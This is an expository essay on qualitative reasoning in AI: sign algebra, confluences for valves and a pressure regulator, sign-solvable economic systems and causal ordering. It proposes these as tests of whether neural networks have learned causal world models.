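# Qualitative reasoning as a source of tests for causal world models in neural networks

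## Qualitative reasoning and the question of causal world models

Qualitative reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence that predicts and explains how continuous systems behave without using numerical values. It works from signs, orderings and directions of change, such as "there is no flow", "the pressure is higher on the left" and "the level is rising". The field took shape around 1980. Its researchers mostly studied physical devices such as boilers and circuits, and wrote their models by hand. Neural networks learn their models, if they have any, from data. A network can predict a system well having learned only regularities that happened to hold in its training data, not the causes behind them. Qualitative reasoning may help to show which of these a network has learned, because qualitative models state which way a cause pushes its effect and when it has no effect.

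Someone who understands a valve in a pipe knows that opening it further normally raises the flow. They also know that opening it has no effect on the flow when the pressures on both sides are equal, and that fluid runs backwards through it when the pressure difference is reversed. *Expertise in Qualitative Prediction of Behaviour* (Bredeweg, 1992), a doctoral thesis that reviews the field, describes a valve between two tanks in this way. The first two columns below are based on that description, and the last column adds the effect of opening the valve, which follows from the same physics.

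| Pressure on the left minus pressure on the right | Flow through the open valve | Effect of opening the valve further |
|---|---|---|
| plus | left to right | more flow to the right |
| zero | none | none |
| minus | right to left | more flow to the left |

We can test whether a neural network has learned this by having it predict the flow from the two pressures and the valve's opening. If it predicts more flow to the right when the valve opens, that is weak evidence, because a network that links "open" with "more flow" and ignores the pressures would make the same prediction. Only cases where the pressure difference is zero or negative can distinguish that network from one that has learned how the pressures affect the flow.

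### Quantities, signs and landmarks

In qualitative reasoning, a quantity is any continuous property of a system, such as a pressure or a water level. A qualitative value is a symbol that stands for a range of numbers. The simplest scheme has three values (minus, zero and plus), and [x] denotes the sign of x. Bredeweg points out that this scheme is practical because zero means the same thing for every variable, so one calculation can combine the signs of different variables.

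A quantity can increase, stay steady or decrease whatever its sign, so its direction of change is a separate piece of information. A ball on its way up has a positive velocity that is decreasing. At the top, the velocity is zero and still decreasing, which is why the ball comes down.

Many everyday conclusions cannot be drawn from signs and directions of change alone. Forbus (1984), in *Qualitative Process Theory*, gives the example of a kettle on a lit stove. We can infer from directions of change that the water heats up, but not that it will boil. That inference requires a landmark, a value at which behaviour changes in kind, such as zero, a boiling point or the brim of a tank. Kuipers (1984), in *Commonsense Reasoning about Causality*, models a closed container of gas next to a heat source. The model contains no numbers, only the relations that heat flows in faster when the temperature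 difference is larger and that the flow is zero when the difference is zero. A program derives from these relations that the gas warms until it reaches the temperature of the source and then stays there.

Landmarks do not have to be fully ranked. *Qualitative Physics*, Forbus's survey of the field, describes a pot of water that is warmer than its freezing point and cooler than both its boiling point and the stove. The description omits whether the stove is hotter than the boiling point, so we cannot tell whether the water will boil. This gap is useful because it shows which further fact we would need.

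Under the relevance principle in Forbus's 1984 paper, the distinctions used to divide a number line must matter to the reasoning at hand. If the estimate of a pan's temperature widens from 70–80 to 70–85 degrees Fahrenheit, the account of what is happening doesn't change. If it widens to 70–220, the water in it might be boiling. Labels such as "tall" and "very tall" violate the principle because no physical behaviour starts or stops at the line between them.

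An operating region is a range of conditions within which one set of qualitative equations holds. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, give the example of a valve, which behaves differently when fully closed than when fully open. Its model therefore needs different sign equations, which they call confluences, for different parts of the range. They also warn against component models that depend on an unstated assumption of favourable surroundings. For example, the rule "if the switch is on, current flows" holds for the light switches in most offices, but it is false of switches in general because current also needs a voltage. If two switches are in series, one can be on and carry no current because the other is off. Like the network that does not use the pressures, the rule fails because it was formed where the other condition always held.

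### Where the field came from

The first qualitative reasoning programs tried to solve textbook problems in physics and mathematics, and their builders found that equations alone were not enough. Johan de Kleer's program NEWTON, which reasoned about a cart on a roller coaster, first listed everything the cart could do (slide on, slide back, fall off) and used algebra only when that list did not settle the question. In 1978 Patrick Hayes circulated a manifesto for a "naive physics", a formal account of what ordinary people know about the physical world.

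Three papers in a single 1984 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* set the main directions for qualitative reasoning. De Kleer and Brown (*A qualitative physics based on confluences*, 1984) built models from components such as valves and pipes. Forbus built them from processes, such as heat flow and boiling, that start and stop when orderings between quantities change. Kuipers started from constraints among quantities, a weakened form of differential equation.

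Their purposes overlapped. Kuipers had watched a physician explain an unusual case of kidney disease. The physician made useful predictions without exact values for many of the patient's quantities, some of which the physician could not have measured. Forbus wanted programs to reach commonsense conclusions, for instance that a sealed boiler can explode, or that one can pull a block with a string but not push it. He had also worked on STEAMER, a training system for operators of ships' steam plants, where the task was explanation. Instructors at a US Navy school asked their students how warmer water entering the boiler affects the temperature of the steam leaving the superheater, the second heating stage. The steam temperature falls, because warmer water boils sooner, so the boiler makes more steam, which passes through the superheater faster and picks up less heat on the way. One can reach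 this answer without numbers by tracing in order how each change causes the next.

Getting that order right was difficult. Forbus (1993), in *Qualitative process theory: twelve years after*, recalls that a demonstration of a pressure-reducing valve took two weeks to build and that the next two months produced mostly failures. One failure concerned causal direction. A single constraint links heat, temperature and mass. By passing a disturbance through it, a program could produce the correct explanation that adding heat raises the temperature, but also the incorrect one that adding heat reduces the amount of substance. Because a constraint does not by itself fix the direction of dependence, Forbus added it by marking heat and mass as quantities that processes act on directly, and temperature as a quantity that depends on them.

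Testing a neural network against the behaviour expected from the hand-written model is a new use of this work.

### What it means for a network to have a world model

The phrase "world model" has no settled meaning. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, complain that researchers apply it to simulators, to networks that predict the next observation, and to whatever a large generative model has implicitly learned. They distinguish between a predictor, which gives what is likely to happen next, a representation, which compresses observations into usable variables, and a causal model, which contains the mechanisms needed to work out the effect of an intervention.

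Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model in a way that experimenters can check. They treat a network as a function f₁ from inputs to internal states, followed by a function f₂ from internal states to outputs. The input comes from the world through some process of observation α, such as a camera. A modelling function φ₁ maps each state w of the world to a simplified image of it. For a robot vacuum cleaner, this image might be the robot's place on a floor plan. The internal states contain a world model if a simple function g recovers the image from them, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every w, at least to a good approximation. Usually g is linear and is called a linear probe. It must be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could do the modelling itself, and finding one would reveal little about the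 network.

Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function extracts the same image directly from the input, and "emergent" only if none extracts it from the output. In the valve example, if the network receives both pressures as numbers, their difference is already a linear function of the input, so finding that difference inside the network with a linear probe does not show that the network learned it.

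A network might also contain an accurate image of the world that never affects its output. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model causal if it determines some aspect of the output. Formally, there must be a function φ₂ such that φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z)) for an internal state z, where h picks out that aspect. If the image determines the entire output, the model is causally complete. Their main example comes from work by Alec Radford and colleagues in 2017 on a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron is causal in this sense but far from causally complete, since sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

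"Causal" here describes the link between a representation and the network's output, whether or not the representation contains any causes in the world. The sentiment neuron represents one fact about a reviewer and no dependency between facts, and Li and colleagues explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work. The valve example requires a causal world model in the fuller sense, which is an internal representation of a system's variables and dependencies that the network uses to produce its predictions, including predictions under intervention.

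### Intervention, and why accuracy is not enough

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose the operators of a plant open a valve only when the upstream tank is under high pressure. In the plant's records, an open valve always goes with a strong forward flow. A network that learns from these records can predict the flow from the valve position alone, and it will be right as long as the operators keep to this practice. If someone opens the valve when the pressures on both sides are equal, the network will predict a strong flow even though there is none.

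*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) points out that predicting what follows an action is not equivalent to predicting its causal effect. According to Kori and Russo, the two coincide when every action has some chance of occurring in every state, and no unmeasured factor influences both the action and the outcome once the state is known. Choosing actions at random satisfies the second condition. The plant's records violate the first, and more records of the same kind would not help. In a simplified valve where flow equals opening times pressure difference, records that all have a pressure difference of 2 perfectly fit the rule "flow equals twice the opening". This rule and the correct one give different flows only at other pressure differences, and at a negative difference they predict flow in opposite directions.

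*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in simulated robot tasks. In Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target position. The demonstrations come from an expert, so an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, and a network can predict the next scene largely without using the action it receives. A network trained on images of Push-T did badly when tested on Avoid-T, where the agent must steer around the block. Each position and each movement in Avoid-T was familiar from training, but the combinations were new.

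Part of that failure came from reading the images. Networks that received the true positions instead planned about as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, or better. But even those networks did worse in tasks that required precise contact with an object, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. In the older vocabulary of qualitative reasoning, free motion and contact are different operating regions. The errors were largest where the effect of an action depends on which region the system is in, a dependence that qualitative models make explicit.

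*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a similar case in physics, a network that predicted the paths of planets accurately. When the researchers trained it further on a small set of force vectors, its force predictions followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. Kuipers had noticed the same weakness in hand-written models. One can describe the heated gas by a rule that heat flows in at some positive rate until the temperatures match. The rule predicts the simple case correctly but does not extend to a gas that also loses heat to the surrounding air, because it leaves out the fact that the temperature difference controls the rate.

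### Answers, responses and internal states

A test can examine a network's answers, its responses to changed inputs, or its internal states. A good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on another.

Answers are the easiest evidence to collect. One can ask any language model what happens to the flow when a valve between equal pressures opens further, even if its developer gives no access to the model's workings. But a correct answer may come from memory. Li and colleagues imagine a program that perfectly predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. A language model could similarly answer the valve question by recalling a common textbook sentence.

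An experimenter can examine a network's responses by changing one input, holding the others fixed and comparing the outputs. The network does not have to describe a cause in words. Nam and colleagues took situations from the training data, replaced the recorded action with a set of alternatives and measured how much the network's internal prediction changed. It changed less in situations where the expert's goal had left little choice of action. They add that low sensitivity does not necessarily mean a wrong prediction. For example, opening the valve between equal pressures should produce no response. The size of the response therefore cannot distinguish a network that does not use the valve's state from one that accounts for the equal pressures. The experimenter also needs to know the correct response in each case, including its direction, which a qualitative model can supply.

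Even a full set of correct responses does not show how the network produces them, so its internal states also have to be examined. A probe might recover the pressure difference from those states, but as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses, being able to decode information does not establish that the network uses it. A more direct test would be to leave the input alone, set the internal representation of the pressure difference to zero, and check whether the predicted flow stops and whether opening the valve no longer has an effect. The edit has to be selective, since one that damages unrelated parts of the state could also stop the flow. The same paper therefore compares its edits with random edits, edits aimed at the wrong target, and no edit at all. It also requires an edit to produce the intended events over many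 predicted steps, not just change the next output.

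## How signs, zeros and reversals pass through a system

The pressure difference across a valve determines whether opening it changes the flow, and in which direction. To find similar dependencies in a device with many parts, we need rules for calculating with signs alone. These rules fit into two small tables.

### Adding and multiplying signs

| Sum | − | 0 | + |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | ? |
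| 0 | − | 0 | + |
| + | ? | + | + |

| Product | − | 0 | + |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | + | 0 | − |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + | − | 0 | + |

The question mark stands for an undetermined sign. The sums 5 + (−3), 3 + (−5) and 4 + (−4) all add a negative number to a positive one, but the results are positive, negative and zero, so the signs of the terms alone don't determine the sign of the sum. Forbus notes in his version of the addition table that, in the two uncertain cells, the sum takes the sign of the term with the larger magnitude and is zero if the magnitudes are equal. We can therefore often determine the sign by knowing which term has the larger magnitude, without knowing either number.

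In the product table, the signs of two factors always determine the sign of their product. If the sign of one factor is unknown, the sign of the product is unknown too, unless the other factor is zero, which makes the product zero.

The value "?" changes what equality means. Dormoy and Raiman (1987), in *Assembling a Device*, call two qualitative values "qualitatively equal" if they are the same or if at least one of them is "?". A confluence, an equation among signs, therefore holds when its terms include both a plus and a minus, because their sum is "?" and "?" is qualitatively equal to zero. Qualitative equality is not always transitive. Plus is qualitatively equal to "?", and "?" to minus, but plus is not qualitatively equal to minus. Trave-Massuyes (1992), in *Qualitative reasoning over time*, notes that going from a = b and b = c to a = c is safe only when b has a definite sign. Ordinary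 algebra can therefore go wrong when applied to signs. For instance, x − x is zero for every number x, but plus minus plus is "?".

### From an equation to a confluence

We can obtain a confluence by differentiating an ordinary equation and keeping only the signs. Take y = x·z. If x changes by dx and z by dz, the new value of y is (x + dx)(z + dz), so y has changed by z·dx + x·dz + dx·dz. For small changes the last term is negligible, which leaves

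dy = z·dx + x·dz.

Let ∂x stand for the sign of the change in x. The confluence is then ∂y = [z]∂x + [x]∂z, where the equals sign means qualitative equality. If z stays fixed, ∂z is zero and only ∂y = [z]∂x remains. The effect of x on y has the sign of z, vanishes when z is zero and flips when z changes sign. In this example x rises from 2 to 4:

| z | y before | y after | Effect of raising x |
|---|---|---|---|
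| 3 | 6 | 12 | y rises |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| −3 | −6 | −12 | y falls |

As long as z stays fixed, this result holds for changes in x of any size. The change in y is exactly z times the change in x, so when z = 0, changing x has no effect on y.

In a sum such as y = x + z, by contrast, the change is dy = dx + dz, so x has the same effect whatever the value of z. If z can switch off or reverse the effect of x, that is therefore a sign that the two variables interact, as they do in a product. In a quotient such as y = x/z, the effect of x also reverses when z changes sign, but no value of z makes it zero, because y is undefined at z = 0.

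If x affects y through a chain of variables, the sign of the effect is the product of the signs of the links. Two negative links therefore give a positive effect, and a single zero link makes the whole effect zero. If x also affects y by another route, we add the signs of the two routes. The sum is undetermined only if one route is positive and the other negative.

### The valve in three operating regions

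In a 1982 conference paper, de Kleer and Brown describe a valve by the equation

A·dP + P·dA − dQ = 0,

where P is the pressure drop across the valve, A the area open to the flow and Q the flow. This is the product rule applied to Q = A·P. The flow through a real valve need not be proportional to the pressure drop, but the signs are the same for any law in which the flow is the area times an increasing function of the pressure drop that is zero at zero.

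While the valve is partly open, A is positive. De Kleer and Brown also take P to be positive, which gives ∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0. If we allow P to have any sign, the confluence becomes ∂P + [P]∂A − ∂Q = 0. With that one change, their full model is as follows.

| Operating region | Area | Present values | Changes | Next region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A at its maximum | P = 0 | ∂P = 0 | working, if A falls |
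| Working | between zero and the maximum | [P] − [Q] = 0 | ∂P + [P]∂A − ∂Q = 0 | open, if A rises far enough; closed, if it falls far enough |
| Closed | A = 0 | Q = 0 | ∂Q = 0 | working, if A rises |

The open region is an idealisation in which the valve offers no resistance, so the pressure drop across it is zero and the rest of the system determines the flow. In the closed region, the flow is zero and the rest of the system determines the pressure drop.

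In the working region, the flow has the same sign as the pressure drop, and the factor [P] produces the three effects from the two-tank example. When P is zero, the area term disappears, leaving ∂P − ∂Q = 0, so a change in pressure still changes the flow. When P is negative, widening the valve lowers Q, which is already negative, so the backward flow gets stronger. Widening the valve therefore increases the fluid's speed whether P is positive or negative, and measuring only speed would miss the reversal.

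The equation contains a second product, A·dP, so a change in pressure has no effect on the flow when the area is zero. This effect never reverses, because an area cannot be negative. An effect reverses beyond a zero only if the controlling variable can pass through that zero.

The closed region also shows why the boundaries matter, because its confluence, ∂Q = 0, applies only while the valve stays closed. Opening the valve when there is pressure behind it starts a flow, but this doesn't contradict ∂Q = 0, because the system has moved into the working region, where a different confluence applies.

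None of these equations has an input or an output. De Kleer and Brown point out that if the area increases while the flow stays constant, the pressure drop must decrease. This would happen if a pump forced a fixed flow through the valve. In another system the same change in area would alter the flow instead.

### Round the pressure regulator

A pressure regulator keeps its outlet pressure nearly constant when the supply pressure varies. Inside it, a diaphragm moves with the outlet pressure and partly closes a valve when that pressure rises. The standard textbook version is a simplification. According to Forbus, the steam-plant valve it is based on has two stages, because steam at 1,200 pounds per square inch would rip a single-stage regulator apart.

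De Kleer and Brown trace a rise in supply pressure through the device. The pressure drop across the valve increases, which increases the flow and then the outlet pressure. The diaphragm then moves against its spring and narrows the valve, which restricts the flow. As a result, the outlet pressure rises much less than it would without the diaphragm.

This account leaves open whether the flow could end up lower than before. The higher supply pressure pushes the flow up, the narrower valve pushes it down, and the sum of a plus and a minus is undetermined. We can settle the question by looking at all the parts together.

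Dormoy and Raiman number five points along the pipe. Point 1 is the inlet, the valve lies between points 2 and 3, the diaphragm responds to the pressure at point 4, and point 5 is the outlet. With fluid flowing forward and the valve partly open, they use five confluences:

- From 1 to 2: ∂P₁ − ∂P₂ − ∂Q = 0
- Across the valve: ∂P₂ − ∂P₃ + ∂A − ∂Q = 0
- From 3 to 4: ∂P₃ − ∂P₄ − ∂Q = 0
- From 4 to 5: ∂P₄ − ∂P₅ − ∂Q = 0
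- The diaphragm: ∂P₄ + ∂A = 0

P₁ to P₅ are the pressures at single points, not pressure drops. Let the supply pressure P₁ rise while P₅ stays constant, and suppose the flow falls. Then P₄ must fall, since less fluid flows from point 4 to point 5. The diaphragm opens the valve wider, P₃ falls, and P₂ rises. The valve now has more pressure in front of it, less behind it and a wider opening, so the flow through it must rise, which contradicts the assumption.

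If the flow instead stayed the same, P₄, the valve area and P₃ would not change either. But P₂ rises, so the flow would again have to rise, contradicting the assumption. The flow must therefore rise, with P₄ rising and the valve narrowing. The feedback can weaken the increase in flow but cannot turn it into a decrease, because the valve narrows only if P₄ has risen, and P₄ rises only if the flow has.

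Signs do not show how strongly the feedback weakens the increase, so they cannot be used to distinguish a good regulator from a poor one. The confluences also describe a device that settles immediately. A real regulator might overshoot and oscillate before settling, but Brown and de Kleer deliberately leave this behavior out of their models.

If the supply and outlet pressures both rise, the five confluences determine that the valve narrows but not whether the flow rises or falls. Dormoy and Raiman combine them to obtain ∂A = −∂P₁ − ∂P₅ and ∂Q = ∂P₁ − ∂P₅. The valve narrows because both terms in the first expression are negative. The flow rises if the change at the outlet is negligible compared with the change at the supply, and falls if the reverse is true.

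Dormoy and Raiman combine confluences with the qualitative Gauss rule, which lets us eliminate a variable between two confluences provided that no other variable drops out in the same step. Suppose two pipes are joined end to end, with pressures P at the left, R at the joint and S at the right. Their confluences are ∂P − ∂R − ∂Q = 0 and ∂R − ∂S − ∂Q = 0. Adding them removes ∂R and leaves ∂P − ∂S − ∂Q = 0, which is the confluence of a single pipe. The condition is necessary because a sign minus itself can be "?", so removing a second variable at the same time could discard a real uncertainty. Even with this rule, large models can be hard to solve. Dormoy and Raiman note that solving confluences is NP-complete, which means that no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

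### When signs alone determine the answer

Economists studied this question before AI researchers did. They often knew, for example, that a higher price reduces demand, but not by how much. *Sign-solvability* (Brualdi and Shader, 1995) traces the subject to Paul Samuelson, who asked when the signs of the relationships in an economy determine the direction of its response. The general method, which economists call comparative statics, compares the equilibria of two systems that differ only in a few parameters.

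Brualdi and Shader use the market for bananas as an example. Let S(p) be the quantity that farmers supply at price p, and D(p, a) the quantity that consumers demand when their taste for bananas is a. In equilibrium the two are equal. If taste changes by da, differentiating S(p) = D(p, a) gives

(S′ − D′)·dp = Dₐ·da,

where S′ and D′ are the slopes of supply and demand against price, and Dₐ is the slope of demand against taste. Supply rises with price and demand falls with it, so S′ is positive and D′ is negative. Subtracting a negative number from a positive one gives a positive result, whatever their sizes. Since Dₐ is also positive, the price rises when people come to like bananas more. The quantity sold rises too, because farmers supply more at the higher price.

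*On Sign-Solvable Linear Systems and their Applications in Economics* (Hanson, 2009) uses determinants to analyze the same kind of market. A system of linear equations is sign-solvable if every choice of numbers with the given signs yields a solution, and these solutions all have the same signs. In the two equations for price and quantity, each relevant determinant is a sum of terms with the same sign, so its sign is never ambiguous.

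This condition is hard to meet. A system of three equations in three unknowns cannot be sign-solvable if all nine coefficients are non-zero, because the six terms of its determinant cannot all have the same sign. Missing connections between variables therefore make it easier for signs to determine the answer. Yamada and Kitahara report that a square system with a non-zero determinant is sign-solvable exactly when its signs fit a certain standard pattern or a slight modification of it. *The Structure of Qualitatively Determinate Relationships* (Lady, 1983) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the signs of the coefficients and of the right-hand sides to determine the signs of the solution. Lady attributed renewed interest in the problem partly to the need to understand large computer models.

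When signs alone do not determine the direction of a change, other knowledge may. Suppose that supply fell as the price rose. S′ and D′ would then both be negative, and the sign of S′ − D′ would be undetermined. But if the price rises whenever demand exceeds supply, the market can return to equilibrium after a small disturbance only if S′ − D′ is positive. Knowing that the equilibrium is stable is therefore enough to conclude that a stronger taste for bananas would raise the price and, in this market, reduce the quantity sold. Samuelson called this link between stability and comparative statics the correspondence principle. Quirk, Maybee and Bassett (1968), in *Qualitative Economics and the Scope of the Correspondence Principle*, studied systems with and without the assumption of stability.

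Holding a variable fixed can also reduce the number of possible outcomes. Hanson considers a good with one substitute and one complement, a product that people buy along with it, as they buy buns with hot dogs. A rise in the substitute's price increases demand for the good, but if the complement's price rises too, that reduces demand. When the complement's price can change, Hanson finds five possible patterns of signs, including one in which the good's price and quantity both fall. If the complement's price stays fixed, the opposing effect disappears, and the good's price and quantity must both rise.

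### Three ways for an effect to be zero

An experimenter who changes x and sees no change in y may be looking at any of three situations.

In the first case, another variable has switched the effect off, as in y = x·z at z = 0. No change in x, however large, affects y until z moves away from zero. Increasing x then raises y if z is positive and lowers y if z is negative.

An effect can also be zero only to first order, that is, in the limit of very small changes. For y = x², the rule gives dy = 2x·dx, which is zero at x = 0, but moving x from 0 to either 1 or −1 raises y to 1. A small step of 0.1 raises y by only 0.01, which is easy to mistake for no change. The effect also reverses at x = 0, because x itself controls its sign. Raising x lowers y when x is negative and raises y when x is positive. The dx·dz term neglected in the product rule can produce a similar result. If y = x·z and both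 x and z rise from zero, the rule gives dy = 0, but y becomes positive.

Finally, two opposing effects may cancel. Suppose that y = u − v, where u and v both equal 2x. Changing x changes u and v equally, so y stays the same. If we vary only x, we cannot distinguish this from a case where another variable has switched off x's effect on y. But both routes are still active, so y rises with u if we hold v fixed. If u were 2.1x instead of 2x, y would also change with x.

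| Case | Small change in x | Large change in x | Change in y from signs alone | What makes an effect appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = x·z at z = 0 | none | none | 0 | moving z away from zero |
| y = x² at x = 0 | almost none | y rises | 0 | a larger change in x |
| y = u − v, with u = v = 2x | none | none | ? | holding u or v fixed |

Sign algebra gives a question mark for cancellation and a zero for the other two cases. A zero that comes from a zero factor follows from the structure of the equation, whereas two opposing terms cancel only if their sizes match. To tell the other two cases apart, we have to look beyond small changes. For y = x², the signs of the values themselves are enough, because [y] = [x][x] is zero at x = 0 and plus everywhere else.

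### Processes that start and stop

Forbus's qualitative process theory gives similar results for zeros and reversals, but it builds its models from processes instead of components. Each process description lists the objects involved, the conditions under which the process is active, the relations that hold while it is active, and the quantities it changes. In Forbus's description of heat flow, the process is active when a path that heat can follow joins two objects and the source is hotter than the destination. The rate of flow increases with the temperature difference. The process lowers the heat of the source and raises the heat of the destination at that rate.

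These last two changes are direct influences, which add to or subtract from the rate at which a quantity changes. Only processes have direct influences. All other dependencies are qualitative proportionalities. One quantity is qualitatively proportional to another if it strictly increases (or, in the negative form, strictly decreases) as the other increases and everything else stays the same. For example, the water level in a cup is qualitatively proportional to the amount of water.

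A qualitative proportionality contains very little information. Forbus lists several equations that would all satisfy the proportionality for the cup, "assuming appropriate range restrictions", including one where the level equals the amount squared and another where it equals the amount times the temperature. The restrictions are needed because the square increases with the amount only when the amount is positive, and the product only when the temperature is positive. Outside those ranges the effect would vanish or reverse, and the proportionality would no longer hold.

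A qualitative proportionality also does not specify where a quantity is zero. Forbus specifies this with a "correspondence" between particular values. For example, the force in an elastic band increases with its length, and a correspondence links zero force to the band's resting length. These two facts together imply that a band stretched beyond its resting length pulls.

The theory handles effects that vanish or reverse through the conditions under which processes are active. When two objects reach the same temperature, heat flow between them stops, along with all its influences, so a better conductor between them would make no difference. If the object that was receiving heat becomes the hotter one, heat flow starts in the other direction, with source and destination exchanged. The valve's confluence represents such changes with the factor [P], whereas this theory represents them as one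 process stopping and another starting.

The next step is to work out the direction in which each quantity changes, which Forbus calls resolving its influences. Direct influences add up. If water enters a tank at one rate and leaves at another, the signs conflict, but knowing which rate is larger tells us whether the amount of water rises or falls. Qualitative proportionalities are harder to combine because the form of the function is unknown. Suppose a quantity increases with one variable and decreases with another. If both variables rise, we cannot tell what the quantity does, even if we know which rises faster. If the first rises and the second stays constant, the quantity rises.

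Two restrictions ensure that the steps of this calculation can be done in order. No quantity may both have direct influences on it and depend on other quantities through proportionalities, and the proportionalities may not form a loop. Feedback is still possible because physical feedback loops include a step that takes time. For example, the amount of water in a tank affects the level and pressure, which affect how fast water flows out. The outflow is a direct influence on the amount, so it changes the amount gradually.

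Forbus also assumes that every change in a physical system comes, directly or indirectly, from some process, which he calls the sole mechanism assumption. It lets us predict that something will have no effect because there is no route by which it could have one. Water running through the pipes in a basement does not wet anyone's feet, but if a pipe leaks, a new process creates the missing route. If the theory's list of processes omits one, it will predict no change where a change occurs.

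To find out what happens next, Forbus checks which landmarks each changing quantity is moving towards. When the water in a kettle reaches its boiling point, for example, boiling becomes active. Forbus describes boiling as a negative influence on the heat of the water, equal to the rate at which heat arrives from the stove. Because the two rates are equal, the influences cancel instead of giving a question mark, and further heating produces steam without making the water hotter.

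Quantities change continuously, so a quantity can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero. Forbus adds that leaving an equality takes only an instant, whereas reaching one usually takes some time. A ball thrown upwards takes time to slow to a velocity of zero, then has that velocity for only an instant.

### What gives an equation its direction

Forbus specifies the direction of dependence by hand, as he did for heat, mass and temperature. The law F = m·a can be solved for force, mass or acceleration. He makes acceleration depend on force and mass because we can push an object to accelerate it but cannot apply an acceleration directly, and pushing a solid object does not change its mass.

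In 1986, two pairs of researchers disagreed about how to derive causal direction from a model whose equations don't specify it. Yumi Iwasaki and the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon published an account of causality in devices, de Kleer and Brown replied, and Iwasaki and Simon answered them, all in the same volume of *Artificial Intelligence*. Iwasaki and Simon worked out the direction from which variables are set from outside the system and which equations must be solved first. De Kleer and Brown followed a disturbance from one component to the next.

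Simon developed the first method, causal ordering, in the 1950s. It starts with a self-contained system, which has as many equations as unknowns and determines a unique value for each. We find the smallest groups of equations that we can solve on their own, solve them, substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat. Each variable depends directly on the variables in its equation that we solved earlier. Iwasaki (1988) points out in *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure* that the method requires only which variables appear in each equation with a non-zero coefficient, not the equations' exact form. When we apply the method to changes in the valve, a zero coefficient can remove a causal arrow. If there is no pressure drop, the area term has a zero coefficient, so a change in area no longer causes a change in flow.

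Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, illustrates the method with the gas law PV = kT, where P is now the pressure of a gas, V its volume, T its temperature and k a constant. Suppose that the gas is in a rigid container surrounded by a bath at constant temperature. The container sets the volume and the bath sets the temperature, so the system consists of three equations:

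V = c₁, T = c₂, PV = kT.

We can solve the first two immediately, and only then the third. Volume and temperature are therefore causes of pressure.

If the same gas is instead held under a freely moving piston that carries a weight, the weight sets the pressure once the piston has settled. The equation P = c₃ replaces V = c₁, and we solve for the volume last. The gas law is the same, but the arrow from volume to pressure is reversed. Doubling the absolute temperature doubles the pressure in the rigid container, whereas under the piston it doubles the volume and leaves the pressure unchanged.

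Getting the right causal ordering depends on choosing the right equations. Iwasaki (1987), in *Generating Behavior Equations from Explicit Representation of Mechanisms*, gives the example of a condenser, in which cooling water turns steam back into liquid without mixing with it. We can write one equation for the mass of steam entering and leaving and another for the mass of cooling water. If we replace the cooling water equation with a balance of the total mass, the numerical solution stays the same, but the causal ordering now makes the outgoing cooling water depend on the steam. Each equation must therefore represent one mechanism, and we cannot check this by mathematics alone. Iwasaki wrote a program that generated equations from descriptions of the processes in parts of a coal power plant. In three of six cases it produced one equation too many. After Iwasaki corrected the causes of these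 errors, the resulting orderings agreed well with the views of an expert on the plant.

De Kleer and Brown's method also describes each component without specifying inputs or outputs. In their account, a disturbance enters the device and each component passes it on to its neighbours, so every effect follows its cause. But their equations contain no such sequence, because they describe a device that has already settled. De Kleer and Brown acknowledge this and place the sequence in "mythical time", an imagined interval during which the components pass the disturbance along until all the equations hold again.

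The two methods treat feedback differently. In Dormoy and Raiman's five equations for the regulator, the supply and outlet pressures are set from outside. The flow, the valve area and the three inner pressures must be solved together, so causal ordering treats them as a single group. It draws arrows from the two outside pressures to the group but none within it. De Kleer and Brown's method gives the step-by-step explanation an engineer would want, in which the flow rises, then the pressure rises, and then the valve narrows.

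To give that explanation, the method has to get round a loop by assuming that one influence matters more than another before working out both. Dormoy and Raiman show how this can fail when the supply and outlet pressures rise together. Starting from the inlet, the method predicts that the flow increases, although the flow will decrease if the outlet pressure rises enough. Causal ordering avoids this mistake but does not explain what happens inside the loop. In 1987, Iwasaki considered Simon's approach broadly consistent with the methods that propagate disturbances, and somewhat more general.

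Causal ordering can also give arrows that look wrong. Iwasaki's 1988 paper describes a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The outflow equals the drain opening times the pressure at the bottom, and the pressure is proportional to the amount of water. In equilibrium, the outflow also equals the inflow. In the causal ordering, the tap sets the inflow, which determines the outflow. The outflow and the drain opening determine the pressure, which determines the amount of water. Most people would instead say that more water raises the pressure, which makes the outflow faster.

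Trave-Massuyes took such results as evidence that we cannot recover causes from a static model at all, because causes act over time. Iwasaki's solution was to partly restore time to the model by replacing the equation "outflow equals inflow" with one in which the amount of water changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow. At any moment the amount is already fixed, like the volume of the rigid container. It determines the pressure, which together with the drain opening determines the outflow. The causal arrows now match intuition. Weinberger argues that both models can be correct, because they describe the tub over different lengths of time.

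The two models differ on how opening the drain further affects the outflow. Suppose that 10 litres a minute flow in, the drain opening is 2 and the pressure is 5, in suitable units, so that 10 litres a minute also flow out. If someone doubles the drain opening to 4, the outflow immediately jumps to 20. The water level then falls until the pressure is 2.5 and the outflow is back to 10. In the long run the wider drain and the lower pressure cancel exactly, whatever the starting numbers, because the level keeps changing until outflow and inflow match. The correct sign for the effect of the drain on the outflow is therefore plus just after the change and zero once the tub has settled.

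## What qualitative prediction guarantees, and where it cannot decide

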